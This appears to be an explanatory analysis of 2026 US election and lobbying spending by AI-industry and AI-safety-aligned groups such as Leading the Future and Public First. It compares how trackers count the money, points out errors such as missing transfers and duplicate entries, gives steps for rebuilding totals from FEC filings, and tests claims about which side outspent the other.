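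The Project On Government Oversight and Issue One base their AI totals mainly on lobbying reports, so their figures mostly measure lobbying, unlike other trackers' totals. Issue One has also traced dark money. Its researchers spent a year searching thousands of financial filings to find out who funded 15 groups, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Similar work could identify some donors to the AI nonprofits once more tax returns become public.

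Several advocacy groups also publish trackers. Demand Progress, a progressive group, runs AI Money Watch, which follows only Leading the Future, according to Common Dreams. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* covers 17 committees using data from the FEC, the IRS and other public sources. The unsigned tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* adds state records from Texas and Illinois, and links to a pledge against taking AI money.

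### Why the headline totals differ

| Source | Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending on races** | | | |
| Transformer | Spring | $11.71 million | AI-focused super PACs on both sides |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | June 22 | $47.1 million | The two networks and Meta's Texas and Illinois committees |
| Sledge | October 29 | $50.7 million | The two networks, in primaries only |
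| Citation Needed | November 13 | $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs |
| PaidForPolitics | November 13 | $3.2 billion | All groups, in decided general election races |
| **Money given or raised** | | | |
| Campaign Legal Center | September 29 | More than $180 million | Gifts by AI companies and individuals to super PACs and dark money groups |
| The Tech Oversight Project | June 12 | More than $237 million | Money raised by 17 committees |
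| Public Citizen | June | $294 million | Corporate money from four industries |
| White | Before the election | $444.8 million | All tracked gifts from crypto and AI companies and individuals |
| **Lobbying** | | | |
| Project On Government Oversight | July–September | $7.5 million | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |
| Issue One | January–June | $41.8 million | Large technology companies and trade associations |

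The $180 million and $50.7 million totals differ because the first counts gifts and the second counts spending on races. Sledge's total therefore leaves out Anthropic's restricted gifts to Public First Action, cash the super PACs hadn't spent, and their spending on the general election.

The $250 million figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026). Subtracting the crypto groups' $170 million leaves about $80 million for AI groups, roughly $19 million more than Tech Influence Watch's pages list for the two AI networks. Part of the difference comes from independent AI groups, such as Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, which appear in Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. Later filings could explain some of the rest.

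The Tech Oversight Project's $237 million is harder to explain. Outside donors had given Leading the Future's network about $76 million, and Meta had put $65 million into its state committees. The remaining $96 million or so must come from other groups, announced totals or transfers, but the project's short methods note doesn't give a breakdown.

Totals that nearly agree can still contain errors. The unsigned tracker put the two networks' combined spending at $45.2 million through June 22, and Citation Needed's *Networks* put it at $45.5 million in July. But the unsigned tracker had $1.6 million more for Leading the Future and $1.9 million less for Public First. Cumulative spending can't normally fall between June and July, so at least one figure for Leading the Future is wrong or uses a different definition. The unsigned tracker's figure is more likely to be the problem, because other sources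 also put Leading the Future's spending at about $24 million through June.

The unsigned tracker also reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $95 million by the end of March, about $20 million more than the committee's filings show. Leading the Future had passed exactly $20 million to its two main affiliates by then, so the tracker probably counted those transfers as new money.

A total that combines spending by opposing sides can also mislead. A map on a website called Guardrails Alliance, on a page about Leading the Future, shows $7.02 million spent in New York's 12th district through May. Of that, $4.16 million supported Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat. A reader could easily attribute the whole amount to Leading the Future.

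Labels can cause similar confusion. White's home page describes $351.4 million as "PAC funds on hand" in one place and as "PAC funds raised" in another. The second description adds that the sum includes transfers and money left from earlier cycles, so it is neither a cash balance nor a measure of new money alone.

### Testing Tech Influence Watch on one super PAC

In late October 2026, Citation Needed listed Jobs and Democracy as having raised $2.9 million and spent $16 million. Unless the committee had taken on large debts, the fundraising total must have been incomplete.

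White attributes such mismatches to different deadlines for reporting spending and income. That can't explain most of this gap, because Axios had already reported in July that Public First Action gave the committee nearly $10 million in the second quarter.

Transformer lists the committee's donors through September 30, which makes it possible to work out what is missing:

| Source of Jobs and Democracy's money | Amount | In Tech Influence Watch's total? | New money for the network? |
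|---|---|---|---|
| "Public First Action Inc" | $12.75 million | No | Yes |
| Public First super PAC | $4.05 million | No | No, this is a transfer |
| "Public First Action" | $2.65 million | Yes | Yes |
| Seven smaller donors | $0.25 million | Yes | Yes |
| Remainder, probably mostly refunds from vendors | $1.04 million | No | Probably not |
| **Total** | **$20.74 million** | **$2.90 million** | **About $15.65 million** |

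The third column is inferred, but the two included rows add up almost exactly to Tech Influence Watch's total. "Public First Action" and "Public First Action Inc" are the same nonprofit. It gave a total of $15.4 million under the two names, which matches the amount Koltai found in FEC filings.

White's software appears to have removed the missing $12.75 million as an internal transfer. Removing the $4.05 million that came from the Public First super PAC was correct, but removing the nonprofit's gifts hides money that appears nowhere else in the federal record.

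The tracker probably doesn't have a rule against counting the parent nonprofit's gifts, though, because it includes $8.55 million of them across the three super PACs. The problem may involve the spelling of the donor's name, since the tracker's donor list has separate entries for "Public First Action" and "Public First Action Inc." The software could also have failed to load one or more of Jobs and Democracy's reports. White publishes the code, so a programmer could probably find the cause.

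The figure for Defending Our Values, the network's Republican super PAC, also seems to leave out about $3 million from the nonprofit. Adding both missing amounts raises the network's total from $12.9 million to about $28.7 million by mid-October, which exceeds the $23.3 million the tracker shows in spending, as it should.

The tracker also seems to credit an AI company with $7.5 million in gifts to the network. The amount matches the total of seven gifts from Public First Action, so the company is presumably Anthropic, the only large donor to that nonprofit known by name. If so, the entry conflicts with Anthropic's statement that its money can't go to elections.

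#### Cash shown as zero

Tech Influence Watch lists the Public First network's remaining cash as $0, but the network's three super PACs held about $2.1 million at the end of June. On September 30, Jobs and Democracy still had $670,390 and the Public First super PAC had $478,562, according to Transformer.

In July, the tracker's "remaining" figures appeared to be money raised minus independent expenditures, with negative results shown as $0. For Leading the Future, $75.8 million minus $24.7 million is $51.1 million, and the tracker showed $51.2 million. For Public First, $9.2 million minus $20.8 million is negative, and the tracker showed $0. This isn't a sound way to calculate cash because it leaves out salaries, legal bills and gifts to outside groups.

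But the same formula doesn't produce the tracker's later cash figure for Leading the Future. In November the tracker showed $80.8 million raised and $37.3 million spent, which would leave $43.5 million, yet it listed $0 in cash. The cash field may have stopped working. Whatever the cause, a zero in that field isn't evidence that a network has run out of money.

#### Different totals for the same candidate

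The two trackers also differ on Jobs and Democracy's support for Bores, which is $13.2 million in Tech Influence Watch and $15.03 million in Transformer. The primary was on June 23, so later advertising doesn't explain the difference.

One possible cause of differing totals is how FEC software handles changes. In Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)*, the committee's treasurer told the FEC that a vendor had refunded an entire digital advertising purchase. The committee changed the amount to zero in the rapid report, but the original amount stayed on Schedule E of the periodic report. A donated advertisement for another candidate, Bob Brooks, appeared in the rapid report but not on Schedule E. Two trackers using different forms could therefore get different totals.

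Totals may also include duplicate entries. Tech Influence Watch lists six Jobs and Democracy purchases of $294,142 each from June 15 to June 17 and five of $114,285 each on June 16. These could be equal installments, but if only one purchase of each size was real, the extra entries would inflate the total by about $1.9 million.

Each entry on the FEC's forms includes a running total of the committee's spending on that race, which can help identify duplicate entries. In Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a television purchase of $212,520.26 raises the running total from $3,691,938.50 to $3,904,458.76. If two identical entries each raise the total, the committee is reporting two purchases. If the total doesn't change or the transaction number repeats, one entry is probably a duplicate. Until someone checks the June entries this way, $13.2 million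 to $15.03 million is a reasonable range.

### A checklist for published totals

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the total keep the two AI networks apart? | A page about one network includes ads bought by the other |
| Does it cover only AI? | The title or notes mention crypto, Big Tech or betting |
| Does it measure gifts, income, cash or spending? | The same figure has two different labels |
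| Do income and spending stop on the same date? | A committee has spent more than it raised |
| Does it treat transfers correctly? | The total rises when one committee pays another, or gifts from a nonprofit disappear |
| Does every amount come from a filing? | The sources include "public statements" or "other data" |
| Does a zero mean no money or no data? | Every balance in a network is exactly $0 |
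| Can readers see the committees and individual entries? | The publisher gives only a headline total |
| Has the publisher dated the total and included amendments? | An earlier spending total is higher than a later one |

A total that fails one check may still be useful. Tech Influence Watch's income figure for Jobs and Democracy is wrong, but readers can find the error by checking the tracker's lists of donors and expenditures.

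### Reproducing a total from FEC data

The steps below use the Public First network as an example, but they work for any group of super PACs.

1. **List the committees by FEC number.** Public First is C00930503, Jobs and Democracy is C00928374 and Defending Our Values is C00928390. Numbers are safer than names, which can vary.
2. **Download the data.** The FEC offers spreadsheet files on its website, and programmers can use its public data interface.
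3. **Choose a closing date.** Use the latest version of each periodic report up to that date, and add the column for each reporting period, not the year-to-date column.
4. **Group the donors.** Combine different spellings of the same name, then remove gifts from other committees on the list. Keep gifts from the parent nonprofit.
5. **Check unusual lines.** Remove vendor refunds, which committees report on line 15. Look for gifts on line 17 as well as line 11.
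6. **Add the independent expenditures.** Use Schedule E up to the closing date and rapid reports after it. Compare the two for refunds, donated services and duplicates.
7. **Check the cash.** Opening cash plus all receipts, minus all disbursements, should equal closing cash.

The Public First super PAC's second-quarter filing shows why step 5 matters. It lists $3,910,450 in contributions for the year on line 11 and another $1 million on line 17, which is normally used for interest. Itemized gifts from individuals account for almost all of line 11, so the $1 million must be the gift from Public First Action that both trackers list. Anyone who counted only line 11 would miss it.

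The cash figures in the same filing add up. The committee began 2026 with no cash, received $4,910,450.00 and paid out $4,416,899.94. That leaves $493,550.06, which is the balance it reported.

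## Testing claims about who outspends whom

People on each side of the debate over AI regulation say the other side has more money. Published figures can settle some of these claims, but the answer often depends on which race, date or kind of spending the speaker means.

### What each side says

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." He was contrasting AI companies' lobbying and campaign donations with public opinion.

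Public First's leaders describe Leading the Future as the stronger force without giving a ratio. Brad Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to be able to discuss AI policy without fearing that "the Death Star" would show up at their doorstep. A spokesperson for Public First Action told Transformer that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy" the election. The group sounded more confident in June, when it announced its fundraising and Carson told supporters that its project "is winning," according to Axios. Wimbish (2026) wrote in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that the smaller Guardrails Alliance could not match the AI industry's spending.

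The opposing charge is less specific. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, for example, accused Transformer's funders of an ideological crusade but gave no dollar figure. A testable version of the charge is that safety advocacy depends on a large, well-funded network.

### The two networks on the same date

Citation Needed's latest snapshots show $37.3 million in independent expenditures for Leading the Future's network as of November 22 and $23.3 million for Public First's as of October 22. The resulting ratio of 1.6 to 1 overstates the gap because Leading the Future's total includes an extra month of spending.

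PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* covers both networks using filings through November 11, eight days after the election. It leaves out Building the Future, the data center super PAC in Leading the Future's network, so the table adds that committee's $2.5 million. The last column is a check based on Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, its pages for Think Big and Building the Future, and Citation Needed's figure for American Mission.

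| Committee | PaidForPolitics, November 11 | Other trackers, November 22 to December 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | $19.7 million | $18.8 million |
| American Mission | $16.3 million | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | $2.5 million (added) | $2.5 million |
| **Leading the Future network** | **$38.5 million** | **$37.6 million** |
| Jobs and Democracy | $18.9 million | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | $7.9 million |
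| **Public First network** | **$26.8 million** | **$26.4 million** |

Both columns put Leading the Future's network ahead by about 1.4 to 1, or $11 million to $12 million.

Much of the increase from Citation Needed's $23.3 million isn't new spending. Citation Needed counts $13.2 million in support for Alex Bores, while PaidForPolitics and Transformer both count $15.0 million. Both of the higher counts use FEC data and could include the same duplicate entries, so their agreement doesn't prove the higher figure is right. If the lower figure is correct, Public First's total falls to about $25 million and the ratio rises to about 1.5 to 1.

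The spending gap between the two sides may be smaller than the gap between the two networks. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Tech Influence Watch total of $79 million for all AI super PACs. Subtracting the two networks' spending leaves roughly $14 million for other groups, of which at least $4 million probably supported Bores. The safety-aligned side would total about $41 million, a narrow lead, if its groups spent all $14 million, and about $31 million if they spent only the $4 million. No published breakdown shows which figure is closer to the actual total.

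Two smaller adjustments don't change the order:

- **Company PACs.** PaidForPolitics lists $2.4 million in gifts to campaigns from PACs sponsored by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic's PAC gave only $62,000. Even if all $2.4 million counted as safety-aligned money, Public First's network would still trail.
- **Data centers.** danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, predicted that Leading the Future would also spend on fights over data centers and energy, where Public First was unlikely to oppose it. Leaving out Building the Future on those grounds lowers the ratio only to 1.3 to 1.

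### New York's 12th District

In the race where the AI groups spent the most, the safety-aligned network outspent its rival, the reverse of the national result. Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million to $15.0 million supporting Bores, who lost, while Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against him, a ratio of between 1.6 and 1.8 to 1.

The order also changed during the campaign:

| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
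|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $0.45 million | Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer's *New York* |
| June 23, primary day | More than $7 million | $10 million | The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* |
| Final, two networks | $8.2 million | $13.2 million to $15.0 million | Trackers above |

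In February, Bores's opponents were outspending his AI-linked supporters by more than two to one, but this was no longer true by June.

Most of the money supporting him came very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported a running total of $3.9 million for the race in a rapid report filed on June 10. The PAC must have reported at least another $9 million for advertising in the last two weeks. The primary-day figures are lower than the final ones, probably because advertisements take time to appear in trackers.

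According to the headline of Bores's June 16 article, listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), Silicon Valley "is spending $10 million" against his campaign. The filings show $8.2 million by the end of the race. The headline may have included planned spending, but it doesn't mention that AI-linked groups were spending even more to elect him.

Counting other groups widens the safety-aligned lead. Arizona Capitol Times (2026), citing Tech Influence Watch, reported that three AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores. That is 2.3 times what Leading the Future's network spent against him. WYSU (2026) gives a total of more than $29 million from AI and tech groups, but this combines money for and against Bores, so it can't be used to determine which side spent more.

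None of these figures measures all the money that worked against Bores. Fortune (2026) reports that $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg also helped the winner, Micah Lasher. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so that money doesn't belong in the light-regulation total.

### How the choice of slice changes the answer

The New York race accounted for more than half of the Public First network's spending and about a fifth of Leading the Future's, so the comparison depends heavily on whether that race is included.

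| What is compared | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Who spent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal races, mid-November | $38.5 million | $26.8 million | Leading the Future, 1.4 to 1 |
| New York's 12th District | $8.2 million | $13.2 million to $15.0 million | Public First, 1.6 or 1.8 to 1 |
| Every other federal race | $30.3 million | $11.8 million | Leading the Future, 2.6 to 1 |
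| Texas congressional races, through mid-March | More than three-quarters of AI PAC spending | The rest | Leading the Future, more than 3 to 1 |
| All races, through mid-April | $8.15 million | $3.56 million | Leading the Future, 2.3 to 1 |
| Mid-April to early July | About $16.5 million | About $17.2 million | About even |
| General election | About $10 million | About $1.1 million | Leading the Future, about 9 to 1 |
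| Support for Democrats | $10.3 million | At least $15.6 million | Public First, at least 1.5 to 1 |

The Texas figure comes from The Texas Tribune (2026), and the mid-April figures come from Transformer. The estimates for spring and early summer are Citation Needed's July totals, $24.7 million and $20.8 million, minus the mid-April figures. The $0.7 million difference between these estimates is too small to show which network spent more in that period, because the two trackers' totals can differ by more than that.

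The reported gap in national spending narrowed quickly around the New York primary. WYSU and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) used OpenSecrets data from the day before the vote, which showed $23.5 million for Leading the Future and $16.6 million for Public First, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. CNBC's count at the end of June was more than $24 million to $20 million, or about 1.2 to 1. Late reports on the New York race probably account for most of the change.

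Leading the Future regained its lead in the general election. Its network had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny, and Stan puts the final amount at about $10 million. PaidForPolitics puts Public First's spending at $1.1 million, which makes the ratio about nine to one. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the Public First figure covers only races with a declared winner. Carson told CNBC in July that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. By late October, Citation Needed had found spending by the group in 14 races, compared with 50 for Leading the Future's network a month later.

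Each of these comparisons is accurate for the spending it covers, so a speaker can make Public First look dominant by citing New York or tiny by citing the general election. A fair claim about the whole cycle has to use the first row.

### The comparison matrix

The matrix grades how sure a reader can be about which side spends more. "High" means that correcting the known errors would leave the same side ahead. "Medium" means that the same side would probably stay ahead, but the figures leave out important spending. "Low" means that a reasonable change in definition could reverse the result.

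| Measure | Light-regulation side | Safety-aligned side | Who is ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised, in FEC filings | $75.9 million through June (Leading the Future network) | $28.7 million through September (Public First network) | Light-regulation, 2.6 to 1 | High |
| Money raised, adding large known gifts outside the FEC's records | $115.9 million, with Meta's gifts after refunds | $68.7 million, with Anthropic's gifts | Light-regulation, 1.7 to 1 | Medium |
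| Federal election spending, two networks | $37 million to $39 million | $25 million to $27 million | Light-regulation, about 1.4 or 1.5 to 1 | High |
| Federal election spending, all AI groups | $38 million to $48 million | $31 million to $41 million | Probably light-regulation | Low |
| Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | $1.5 million to $6.0 million (Meta only) | $2.2 million to $2.4 million with Anthropic; $0.3 million to $0.4 million without | Depends on definitions | Low |
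| State election spending | $3.1 million to $6.1 million known | $0.1 million to $1.0 million known | Light-regulation | Medium |
| Grants, 2025 | No published total | About $380 million for all AI safety work | Safety-aligned | High for all work, low for policy alone |

The rows can't be added together, because some of the same dollars appear in more than one of them.

The second row leaves out most of the money given to nonprofits. Public First Action's undisclosed donors may have given about $36 million more, while Build American AI's statements imply that it raised about $60 million. If both estimates are right, the light-regulation side still leads, but neither group has published figures that outsiders can check.

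Which side spent more on lobbying depends on whether Anthropic counts as safety-aligned and how much of Meta's lobbying concerned AI. Meta reported $6.0 million for the quarter, covering every subject it lobbied on. Anthropic reported $1.97 million, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has averaged perhaps $0.3 million to $0.4 million a quarter. With Anthropic included, the safety-aligned side spent more than Meta did on AI if less than about 40 percent of Meta's lobbying concerned AI. Without Anthropic, Meta almost certainly spent more. The row omits trade associations, smaller safety groups, and companies such as Google and OpenAI that don't fit clearly on either side.

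The grants figure combines Coefficient Giving's $351 million in commitments for 2025 with about $29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI work that year. Much of this money pays for technical research and training, so although the comparison shows which side has more philanthropic money, it doesn't show which spends more trying to change laws.

### Which claims hold up

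Steinhauser's statement is false if taken literally. Public First's network accounted for about 41 percent of the two networks' combined election spending, and Anthropic gave another $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit. The article that quotes him includes Anthropic's spending in its lobbying total and notes that some companies favor more oversight.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that most of the election money favors light regulation, for the two networks and for the state races with known spending. This version is probably also true for all AI groups in federal races, but the unassigned $14 million leaves some doubt. Extending it to lobbying would require deciding how to count Anthropic and how much of Meta's lobbying concerns AI.

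"No regulation" also poorly describes what Leading the Future says it wants. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the group favors a national framework and supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act. It still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. Its spending can fairly count as opposition to stricter rules but not as support for having none.

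Public First describes itself as the smaller force, and both networks' filings show that it raised and spent less over the cycle. The claim is false for New York's 12th District, the one race where Leading the Future made a large effort to defeat a candidate. The safety-aligned groups together outspent the industry's super PAC there. Wimbish's description of Guardrails Alliance was reasonable for that group alone, since it had raised about $5 million by mid-June.

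Carson's "Death Star" remark is partly about money that Leading the Future could spend, so past spending alone can't fully test it. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Public First's three super PACs had about $1.8 million at the end of September. The difference suggests that Leading the Future has a much greater capacity to threaten candidates, but the comparison leaves out Public First Action, which can send its super PACs more money and doesn't publish its current balance.

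The evidence supports the claim that safety advocacy has a large, well-funded network behind it. Coefficient Giving alone commits hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI work, and the Public First network has raised at least $69 million. We can't determine whether safety advocacy depends on a few funders while most of Public First Action's donors remain anonymous.

A stronger claim, that safety groups outspend the industry, is false for the two networks' election spending. It can't be settled for political influence as a whole because no totals exist for safety funders' policy grants or for Build American AI's issue advertising.
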